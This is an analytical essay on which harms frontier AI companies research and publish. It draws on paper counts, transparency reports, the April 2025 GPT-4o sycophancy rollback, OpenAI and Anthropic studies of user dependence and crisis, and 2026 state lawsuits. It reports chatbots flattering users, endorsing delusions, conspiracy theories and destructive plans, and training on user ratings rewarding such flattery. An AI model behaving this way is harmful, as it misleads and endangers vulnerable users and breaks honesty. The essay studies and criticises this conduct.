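The argument for putting severe harms first also creates obligations towards users. Handling ordinary harms by releasing a product and then fixing its problems depends on someone watching for those problems. Shah and colleagues say that each stage of a release should come with systems for observing risks, such as monitoring and incident reporting. Usually only the company can do much of this. A company that follows this advice might publish few papers on its chatbot's effects on lonely users, but it should have records of those effects and be able to show what it changed in response.

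Sincere priorities don't easily explain why companies would neglect the AI race or the concentration of power, since anyone who worries most about catastrophes should worry about both. Shah and colleagues note that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a careless rival races ahead, and that AI could help lock in a dictatorship. They leave these subjects out because of the limits on what a single developer can do about them, not because they rank them low. Explaining the neglect of these two subjects therefore also requires the division-of-labour explanation.

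There is decent evidence that many researchers are sincere. According to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), many scientists trying to build AGI feared releasing it before anyone was sure it could be controlled, while many industry leaders were determined to beat China to it. Delaney and colleagues also point out that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motivation for founding OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, although they think growing financial stakes may make the companies care more about profit.

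But researchers don't usually set their own budgets. A company that wanted to avoid awkward findings could hire people who care most about catastrophes, support them generously, and never hire anyone who wanted to study addiction to its chatbot. Avoidance would still explain why the company didn't study addiction, even though every researcher there was sincere.

Researchers acting in good faith may also leave results unpublished. Transformer reports that the time it takes to write papers deters safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon. Damaging results should go unpublished more often than reassuring ones if the company is protecting itself, but about equally often if the researchers are just in a hurry.

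### What each explanation predicts

More than one explanation can be true of the same company, since its researchers may rank catastrophes first while its lawyers worry about lawsuits. So a single neglected topic is weak evidence for any one explanation. The table shows what to expect if each explanation were the main reason for the gaps.

| Explanation | Where the gaps fall | Whether outsiders get data and money | Whether the company publishes bad results |
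|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | On questions whose answers could cost the company money, reputation or freedom to act, especially where outsiders would struggle to find the answer themselves | Little data on those questions. Money goes mostly to safer topics or comes with conditions | Less often than good results, or later and in softer language |
| Division of labour | On questions that outsiders can study without giving up much other work, or where readers would not trust the company. Few gaps where the company alone has the data | Yes, including for embarrassing questions, because this frees the company's own researchers for other work | As readily as good results, in the areas the company does study |
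| Sincere priorities | On harms that fall short of catastrophe, even where the answer would probably flatter the company. Few gaps on the AI race or concentration of power | Generous support for work on catastrophic risks. Slow or little help with other topics, whether or not they are embarrassing | Yes for catastrophic risks, unless the details would help attackers. Results on lesser harms may go unpublished, good or bad |

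## What counts of published papers show

A count of a company's papers on a topic means little without a benchmark. If OpenAI had published two papers on medical advice from chatbots, that would look like neglect compared with a university that had the same overall output and had published twenty, but not compared with one that had also published two. Two of the largest counts therefore compare companies with universities.

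### Responsible AI research from 2010 to 2022

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, started with 1,771 firms that held at least one American AI patent. They collected all of the firms' papers in peer-reviewed journals and conferences from 2010 to 2022, about 680,000 on all subjects, along with about 5.3 million papers from 100 leading universities. They then trained a classifier to pick out the AI papers and, separately, the responsible AI papers. They checked 500 of its decisions by hand and found that 92.4 percent were right. Two other sorting methods gave similar results.

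The firms included 519 that had published AI research, and 34.5 percent of those had published at least one responsible AI paper. More than 250 firms presented work at each of ten leading AI conferences, but only 33, 28 and six did so at the three main responsible AI conferences. Companies' share of papers at the leading AI conferences rose from 29 to 37 percent between 2018 and 2022, while their share at the responsible AI conferences stayed at roughly 20 to 23 percent.

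The 34.5 percent figure is a poor guide to frontier AI companies. A firm needed only one patent to be listed, so the list may well include banks and carmakers. Google, Microsoft and IBM published responsible AI research at rates comparable to elite universities, and half of the 50 most cited papers from the responsible AI conferences had an author from industry. The data also end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and leave out anything companies posted only on their own websites.

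Ahmed and colleagues also compared the topics of 391 responsible AI papers written entirely by company researchers with those of 10,408 written entirely by academics. Company papers more often discussed explainable AI, which helps a firm satisfy regulators and customers. They less often mentioned human rights, moral questions or the environment. This pattern fits the avoidance explanation, but it would also appear if companies left moral questions to philosophers. The comparison also leaves out papers that companies and universities wrote together. If companies were helping outsiders with the topics that outsiders study best, some of that help would probably appear in those papers.

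### Safety research at three companies

Delaney and colleagues counted papers on a much narrower subject, technical work on developing AI safely, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 39 percent were about training models on human feedback and 24 percent were about interpretability. Another 13 percent were about making models reliable in unfamiliar situations, and 11 percent were about testing for dangerous abilities. One paper was about deliberately building misaligned models to study. None was about safety when several AI systems interact, or about using a model safely even if it is working against its developer.

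With only 80 papers, the difference between 1 percent and none is a single paper. Each paper could also go into only one category, so a paper about a deceptive model built to study how AI seeks power might count only as research on power-seeking. Delaney and colleagues corrected their first version after faulty code left out relevant papers. They included a paper only if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there, so the count could miss a project that a university researcher led with a company's help.

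Delaney and colleagues expected three gaps to last, and the best later evidence is on the safety of interacting systems. Strauss and colleagues looked at papers up to March 2025, eight months later than Delaney and colleagues did, and described research on the safety of AI agents as "notably absent" at companies. Their category covers both agents that work alone and agents that interact, so the prediction held at least until then.

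It is not clear whether companies have filled the other two gaps, because Strauss and colleagues grouped research on deceptive models with the rest of alignment and had no separate category for AI that is safe by design. Somebody could find out by sorting the papers published since August 2024 into the original 11 categories. Delaney and colleagues have published their list of papers and their code, so this would not take long.

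A more recent count covers all three companies up to the end of 2025, but it sorts their work only by whether it is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, covers 59 posts on OpenAI's website, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. An AI model sorted them by title. The share of work about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic.

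A falling share doesn't necessarily mean less safety research. If a company publishes 10 safety posts out of 20 one year and 15 out of 50 the next, the share falls from 50 to 30 percent even though it published five more safety posts. The blogger suggests something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where people working on products such as Claude Code may have started to post more. Comparisons between the companies are even less reliable, because DeepMind's index lists research papers, while the other two companies choose what to put on their blogs.

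### High-risk uses of AI

Strauss and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether companies neglect harms from products in use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. To avoid giving a company full credit for a paper with dozens of outside authors, they divided each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half a paper. After this adjustment, the companies had 1,527 of the 9,439 papers and the universities had 3,578.

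They then searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words connected with eight risky uses or effects of AI. They found 67 company papers (4 percent of the companies' total) and 217 university papers (6 percent of the universities' total). They concluded that companies "severely neglect" the risks of AI in use, and pointed out that companies had only eight papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from universities. But the universities published 2.3 times as many papers overall, so it is fairer to compare each subject's share of a group's total.

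| Subject | Company papers | Share of company total | University papers | Share of university total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Influence on users and related behaviour | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
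| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

The companies' shortfall comes entirely from medicine and misinformation. Each subject made up about two and a half to three times as large a share of university papers as of company papers. The other six subjects together made up 3.5 percent of company papers and 3.2 percent of university papers. Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, and nearly the same share to behavioural subjects such as flattery and persuasion. Safety and reliability research as a whole made up 16 percent of company papers and 12 percent of university papers.

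The figures therefore support a narrower claim than Strauss and colleagues make. Companies published unusually little on medicine and misinformation, and both groups published very little on how chatbots influence people.

The avoidance explanation fits the results on accuracy and misinformation quite well. Paying customers want accurate answers, while misinformation often harms people who have never used the product. Medicine is more ambiguous, because hospitals hold the patient records and many work closely with universities, so outsiders may be better placed to do the research. The behavioural result does not fit easily with the division-of-labour explanation. Companies hold nearly all the data on how users respond to chatbots, so under that explanation they should do much more of this research than universities, but both have the same tiny share. However, this result rests on six papers,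 and a seventh would have put the companies ahead.

Many of the papers in the table are not about risk. Strauss and colleagues classed only 26 percent of the medical papers and 18 percent of the finance papers as safety research. A paper on using a language model to summarise hospital records would count towards the medical total even if it never discussed what could go wrong. Research on the risks of these uses is therefore rarer than the table suggests, at both companies and universities.

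The counts also depend on the search words. Strauss and colleagues list three medical words, "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so their search could miss a paper about doctors and patients. Their behavioural words include "sycophancy", "addictive", "persuasion" and "reward hacking" (when a model exploits a flaw in how its training scores it). A study of whether chatbots worsen loneliness might match none of these, while a laboratory study of reward hacking would count even if it involved no users.

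Keyword searches can also return irrelevant papers. When Ahmed and colleagues searched for "fairness", they found a paper about sharing capacity on Wi-Fi networks, and they concluded that keywords alone tend to overstate how much responsible AI research exists. These mistakes affect companies and universities alike unless the two groups use different words for the same thing, which they might well do on sensitive subjects. For example, a company could easily write about "healthy use" where a psychologist would write about addiction.

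The totals are a little uncertain. Elsewhere in their paper, Strauss and colleagues give adjusted totals of 1,272 company papers and 3,140 university papers, and they put the number of university papers on medicine at 57 instead of 53. Using the lower totals raises every share slightly but doesn't change which subjects companies are ahead or behind on.

### Gaps that universities share

Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either group on chatbot addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, found nearly as little in the wider field. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the main conferences on machine learning and language technology. In 2025, these conferences published about 18,000 papers, of which more than 2,000 were about AI safety and 10 about effects on thinking or mental health. Two papers dealt with addiction,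 and none dealt with deskilling, the loss of skills through relying on AI.

They also searched the technical documents that seven companies published with their models from 2022 to 2025, including those for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The documents covered discrimination and hate speech from the beginning, and coverage of cyberattacks and weapons grew over the last two years. The documents contained far less about the effects of relying too much on AI.

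Universities don't sell chatbots, so fear of lost sales can't directly explain why their researchers neglect the same subjects. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest some reasons that apply to everyone. A researcher can spot a racist sentence by reading it and use existing datasets to test for more, but dependence on a chatbot may develop over hundreds of conversations, none of them alarming on its own. Researchers who need to publish will often choose the easier problem.

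They also argue that companies have captured academic research through their money, computing power and hiring, so that academics mostly examine or try to improve what the companies build. If so, universities are a poor benchmark for companies, because companies have influenced the research at both. If both neglected a topic equally, that would be weak evidence that companies are behaving reasonably. The evidence for capture is mixed, though. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers with authors from both companies and universities, although researchers often move between the two.

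The choice of conferences also exaggerates the gap. Psychologists and doctors mostly publish elsewhere, and Chalkidis and Søgaard describe several studies of dependence on chatbots that did not appear at these conferences. MIT's Media Lab carried out one of them with OpenAI, following nearly 1,000 people for four weeks. The figure of 10 papers is good evidence that computer scientists neglect the subject, but it doesn't show how much research exists altogether.

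The number of papers on more familiar ethical and safety topics is growing, but only about as fast as the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI, counted 1,278 responsible AI papers at six conferences in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. Responsible AI papers made up about 8 percent of all papers at the four general conferences among the six, roughly the same share as in 2019. Security and safety was the largest topic, with 641 papers in 2025, followed by fairness and bias with 462.

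Stanford HAI's count doesn't separate companies from universities, so it can't show which of them produced the growth. The number of papers from American researchers fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while the number from China rose from 322 to 812. Most of the best-resourced frontier AI companies are American, but American universities could account for some or all of the fall.

### What developers report about their models

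Most paper counts leave out system cards and similar reports on new models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 such reports and scored each on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the treatment of workers who label data or moderate content. A report got zero for a subject it ignored and three for a detailed evaluation. Developers averaged 0.72, while outside researchers, who produced most of another 183 sources, averaged 2.62.

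This comparison is unfair to developers. Reuel and colleagues found the outside work by searching for evaluations of these subjects, so a study that ignored all of them was unlikely to enter the sample. Developers' reports were included regardless of what they covered, and scored zero on every subject they left out.

Comparing different kinds of developers avoids this problem. Companies averaged 0.55 and nonprofits 0.56, so having no shareholders made little difference overall. Universities averaged somewhat more, at 0.77. The main exception was environmental costs, where nonprofits averaged 1.33 and universities 1.5, but companies only 0.57. The evidence for avoidance is therefore stronger on environmental costs than on the seven subjects as a group.

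Reuel and colleagues' interviews with developers support more than one explanation. One person at a for-profit developer said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us", and that the political climate had led the company to downplay bias. Others said that good tests did not exist for most of these subjects, or that they lacked the staff to run them. The interviews were anonymous and Reuel and colleagues did not intend them to be representative, so they can't show which reason is most common.

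Some companies also report less than they used to. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta gave detailed results on bias with its early Llama models but only vague statements with its most recent one, and they saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Meta knew how to do these evaluations, so a lack of methods probably doesn't explain the change.

Reports on current models are also hard to compare. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven well-known models had reported results on nine public tests of safety and responsible AI. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of these tests, although almost all the developers reported results on several tests of general ability. Stanford HAI adds that companies run their own safety tests but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

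*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The topics companies disclosed least about included how people use the models and what effects that use has. The index had also added questions and companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so some of the fall may come from harder questions and less open newcomers.

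The broadest recent review, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), examines whether companies publish any information on the effects of their models. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that several large technology companies helped to found. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for the study, which covered 13 organisations. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, lists these as Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

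Pratt and Tanjaya rated progress on four practices: sharing information on how people use the models, supporting and publishing research on social effects, reporting incidents and rule-breaking, and sharing feedback from users. They broke these down into 19 more specific activities. The leading organisations had made "significant" progress on usage information and "moderate" progress on the other three. The other organisations had made "limited" progress on incidents and "moderate" progress on research and feedback. The summary describes their progress on usage information as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another.

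Partnership on AI concluded that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies report sexual images of children that users upload or generate, but the extent of most other misuse is unknown. They share information about some security incidents, often privately, but overlook broader harms to users and society. They also put more effort into collecting feedback on security problems than on other safety concerns. The review also found gaps in what companies publish about workers and the environment.

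These findings fit the avoidance explanation better than the division-of-labour explanation, because outsiders can't count harmful conversations unless companies share the data. But the ratings measure only progress since 2025, so a company that had already published a lot could show little progress. Public reviews also can't show what companies tell governments in private.

### Research missing from the counts

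Incomplete databases mainly make companies look less active than they are. Strauss and colleagues took most of their papers from OpenAlex, a public database that contains nothing from Anthropic. They collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers from the companies' websites but did not do this for Meta, which had only 64 papers in their count. Their data also seem to lack an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's citation total by nearly three-quarters.

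A few missing papers could change the results for individual subjects. The five companies would have needed about 15 more papers on misinformation to give it the same share of their output as universities did. Several of these might be on Meta's website, since misinformation is a familiar problem for a company that runs social networks. Missing websites are much less likely to explain why nobody in either group had published on chatbot addiction.

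Unpublished research is harder to account for. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that both companies and universities published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was steepest at Google DeepMind, whose scientists have described tighter limits on publishing. But Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less, so company secrecy can't be the only cause.

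The research that companies withhold affects which topics look neglected. If they mostly withhold valuable techniques, the counts understate their technical research, and ethics makes up an even smaller share of their work than it appears to. Delaney and colleagues think this undercounting is especially likely for research on resisting attacks. If companies mostly withhold embarrassing results, the counts are too low for the topics that critics call neglected.

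## Harms from AI products in everyday use

The main harms are flattery, emotional dependence, worsening mental illness, and bad advice about health or money. Strauss and colleagues found no company papers on chatbot addiction, but their count ended in March 2025. The next month OpenAI published a large study of emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since published more on how their chatbots affect users.

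Companies hold nearly all the data on these harms, so the division-of-labour explanation predicts that they will study the harms well, whereas the avoidance explanation predicts one of the largest gaps in their research.

### Why outsiders struggle to count these harms

Outsiders mostly learn of these harms one case at a time, from a lawsuit, a news report or a patient. A psychiatrist who saw ten patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with a chatbot would be convinced that there was a problem. She still wouldn't know whether it affects one user in a thousand or one in a million, or whether these patients would have fallen ill anyway. To work out a rate, she would need to know how many people had similar conversations without harm, and only the company has those records.

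Measuring how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania would take a very large survey. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent do in a given week, so a survey of 1,000 users would probably include one such person or none. To get within about 20 percent of the true rate, a researcher would need to find about 100 of them, which means surveying roughly 140,000 people. Somebody in a manic episode also may not describe it accurately on a form.

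Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that the alternatives are poor. Public collections of chatbot conversations lean towards casual use. AI companies analyze real use, but often to answer their own questions instead of researchers'.

Bad advice is easier to study from outside the company. Anyone can put 1,000 medical questions to a chatbot and ask doctors to mark the answers. This would show how often the chatbot gets those questions wrong, but not how many people ask them or how many go on to take the wrong dose. The company can find out how many people ask, but usually not what they did next, because few users come back to report it.

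### OpenAI's study with MIT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined OpenAI's usage data with an experiment. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI and seven at MIT's Media Lab. They used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness or affection towards the chatbot, so nobody had to read them. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and followed about 6,000 of its heaviest users over three months.

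Most of these users rarely or never showed any given sign. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. In the researchers' pop-up survey, which drew 4,076 replies, only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend.

In one experiment, researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or anything they chose. The 981 people who finished were less lonely on average than at the start, but also socialised less. Those who used ChatGPT the most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice did better than those who used text, although long use of the neutral voice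 was associated with less socialising and more problematic use.

None of the nine groups went without ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show whether using it made people more or less lonely. The participants also chose how long to use it beyond the daily minimum, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. A trial could distinguish these explanations by paying half of a group of heavy users to stop for a month, and a university could run one without OpenAI's records. But psychosis is so rare that researchers would learn almost nothing about it from a trial of that size.

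Phang and colleagues put the link between very heavy use and dependence in their abstract, though a company that wanted to soften these findings could have led with the fall in average loneliness. They also stressed the importance of looking at particular groups of users as well as the whole platform.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that users soon complained that the updated model praised almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. The withdrawal took about a day.

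OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the mistake. The company trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several measures, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

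Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, conversation and personality. Its safety tests mostly concerned users with bad intentions, though they also included questions about suicide and health. The automated test results looked good, and the small number of ordinary users who tried the update liked it. Some of the expert testers who talked with the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users had responded well.

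The trial with users was unlikely to catch the model's flattery, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then judged it in the trial partly by the same measure. No test before the release measured flattery directly.

A 2023 Anthropic paper led by Mrinank Sharma had already reported that training on people's ratings can encourage flattery. In the same month as the update, Phang and colleagues warned that a chatbot might use flattery to win higher ratings. OpenAI had assigned staff to the related question of emotional reliance and published research on it, but still had no release test for it at the time of the update.

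Commenting on the case, the AI Disclosures Project wrote that OpenAI's published studies rarely leave the "sandbox". The study with MIT, published weeks earlier, was an exception. The stronger criticism is that such research had too little influence on what OpenAI released.

Press interest also affected how much OpenAI explained. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the company's first statement relatively thin and said several journalists had already contacted him about the problem. Within days, OpenAI published a longer account, in which it promised to test for flattery and to block releases because of problems with a model's personality, even when trials with users looked good.

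Tests for related problems took longer to develop. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still working on better ways to measure how the model handled mental and emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 500 million weekly users, that would be about 350,000, 750,000 and 750,000 people, with some people in more than one group.

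OpenAI warned that small changes in method could alter these figures considerably. Suppose that 700 of every million users (0.07 percent) show signs of psychosis, and a classifier detects 560 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, it adds about 500 false alarms, and the estimate is 0.11 percent. If it wrongly flags one in 500, the estimate rises to 0.26 percent. OpenAI's post doesn't give the classifier's error rates, which readers would need to judge the figures.

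The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some users would have been ill or suicidal even if they had never used it, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them find treatment. To estimate the harm, OpenAI would have to follow people over time and check, for example, whether delusions grew faster in users whose chatbot agreed with them.

The same post reported improvements after OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared answers to difficult conversations found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On an automated test of hard mental health conversations, 92 percent of the updated model's answers met OpenAI's standard, compared with 27 percent for the version released in August. OpenAI chose conversations that models were likely to get wrong, so 27 percent is not the rate in ordinary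 use. Even so, running a test like this before the August release would probably have revealed a serious weakness.

OpenAI also began training ChatGPT to encourage users to value their friends if they had grown attached to the chatbot. By contrast, a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 had treated contact with real people as competition, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

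### Anthropic's studies of Claude

Anthropic's most critical study of its own product, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at whether Claude leaves people less able to think and act for themselves. The researchers used Claude to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on whether they could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to hand over personal decisions.

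The most common severe problem was that Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, which happened in 0.076 percent of conversations. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable person. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software.

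Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that users had been harmed. Some had acted on a conspiracy theory Claude had endorsed, and others regretted sending messages Claude had written for them. Such signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations. The researchers think the true rate is probably higher, because people often don't return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong.

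Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. This is a weak check because the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of the human's rating in every case the human didn't rate severe.

The paper reports two findings that a company protecting itself might have left out. Among conversations on which users had given feedback, the share with moderate or severe problems appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, although the researchers couldn't tell why. Users also gave the conversations with these problems more thumbs-ups than average. This helps explain how the GPT-4o update passed its trial, and it means a company can lose users' approval by fixing the problem.

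A second Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), led directly to changes in training. Anthropic found about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was flattering or too ready to agree in 9 percent of them overall, 25 percent of those about relationships, and 38 percent of those about spirituality. It gave in more often when users argued with it.

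Anthropic then trained new models on invented relationship problems in which users push back, and tested them by having them continue real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6 did on relationship questions. The models also differed in other ways, so Anthropic doesn't claim the new training caused the whole improvement.

Health made up 27 percent of the requests for guidance and personal finance 11 percent. People asked about medication doses, infant care and credit card debt, and some said they were using Claude because they couldn't afford a professional. The study measured flattery but not whether the advice was correct. Anthropic said it planned to create tests for such high-stakes subjects. Published company research therefore shows much more about the demand for medical and financial advice than about the harm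 from bad advice, which is consistent with the low number of company papers on medicine.

### Anthropic's release of usage data

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude's usage data: a language technology laboratory at Stanford, a psychology laboratory at Oxford, and METR. Each wrote questions that Claude answered about roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of similar conversations, which Anthropic has since made public.

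The Stanford group found that people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo in more than half of conversations. The Oxford group's early results associate Claude's warmth with more positive feelings in users, and its refusals with pushback. METR is studying how much time programmers save. None of the three projects was designed to measure dependence, mental illness or the accuracy of advice.

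Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that research partners could publish findings inconvenient for the company. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude. It removed or edited descriptions covering 3 to 4 percent of the conversations in each study, mostly to hide how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. It also dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading answers.

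Researchers still can't use this data to answer the questions that worry critics most. Each study used a separate random sample, so they can't track whether one person grows more dependent over several months. The samples also leave out everyone who uses Claude through another company's product, an omission for which Strauss and colleagues had criticised Anthropic's research tool in 2025. This matters because people who use a companion app built on Claude might be much lonelier than those who use Claude directly.

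Outsiders could also draw the wrong conclusions from the data. Anthropic warns that its tool tends to describe conversations in the worst light, and that if researchers ask it to name a problem in every conversation, it will report one. The warning is reasonable, but only Anthropic can check it, because the researchers never see the conversations.

Anthropic chose groups that it already knew and trusted, and found the pilot slow and expensive to run. It has invited other researchers to express interest but has not committed to a larger programme. The pilot is very small, but it is what the division-of-labour explanation predicts.

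### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

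The states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection law, so much depends on what the company told the public. They say the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into believing it tested ChatGPT adequately, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update could help the states, because the company admitted that its tests had missed an important risk, but it could also help OpenAI, because the company admitted this publicly and within days.

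Florida sued OpenAI in June, and its accusation bears more directly on whether companies avoid studying these harms. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. So far this is only one side's claim, but if Florida produces those warnings in court, they would be better evidence of avoidance than any count of papers.

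OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, that its protections for young people are better than those of many rivals, and that it wants rules for the whole industry. In August 2026 it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. The incidents in the lawsuits may all predate that release. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

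OpenAI also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to CP24's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it's hurting kids* (2026). This is a weak defence because some teenagers could still be spending hours a day talking to the chatbot, and OpenAI's own research with MIT found that dependence was concentrated among the heaviest users.

Chalkidis and Søgaard see no apparent economic reason for a company to encourage people to use its chatbot less, so they doubt that companies will deal with dependence voluntarily. OpenAI has taken a small step in that direction by adding reminders to take breaks during long sessions. The step would be more convincing if OpenAI published how many people stop when they see a reminder.

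### Research before and after public pressure

Most of the basic research came before the pressure on AI companies. By 2023, researchers had described how human ratings encourage flattery, and OpenAI and MIT were collecting data on emotional dependence in late 2024, more than a year before any state sued. Tests that could stop a release came later. OpenAI promised to test for flattery only after it had withdrawn the GPT-4o update, and it made emotional reliance a standard safety test six months after that. It introduced ChatGPT for Teens two months after Florida's lawsuit.

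Sincere priorities best explain this order in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, and its most formal checks concerned malicious users, cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also published a study of dependence in the same month, which a company afraid of the findings would be unlikely to do.

Avoidance better explains what companies have published since. In one post, OpenAI announced both how many users were in crisis and a 65 to 80 percent fall in unsatisfactory responses. Anthropic reported Claude's flattery along with the training that reduced it. If companies usually wait for a fix before they disclose a problem, the public will hear last about the problems that are hardest to fix. The paper by Sharma and colleagues is an important exception because it reported an apparently worsening trend without a remedy.

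Companies do study harms that only they can count, as the division-of-labour explanation predicts. But that explanation also predicts few gaps in this area, and nobody has yet published good evidence on how often chatbots make mental illness worse. OpenAI could start by comparing signs of delusion among users during the days the GPT-4o update was live with those in the weeks before and after. Its October 2025 post doesn't include this comparison.

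## Effects of AI on jobs

Economists can count jobs from government and payroll records, but they mostly lack data on which workers use AI and for which tasks. The division-of-labour explanation therefore predicts that companies will share usage data and let others measure job losses. The avoidance explanation predicts that companies will publish few papers on job losses and that most of those papers will be reassuring.

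Outsiders have done a lot of this research, and their results conflict. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes several studies of jobs that are "exposed" to AI, meaning AI could do or speed up many of their tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment in exposed jobs had weakened in Denmark, as in the United States, but that changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use. Lambert and Schindler found a falling share of junior hires in exposed jobs, but remote work could explain it. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure and total employment.

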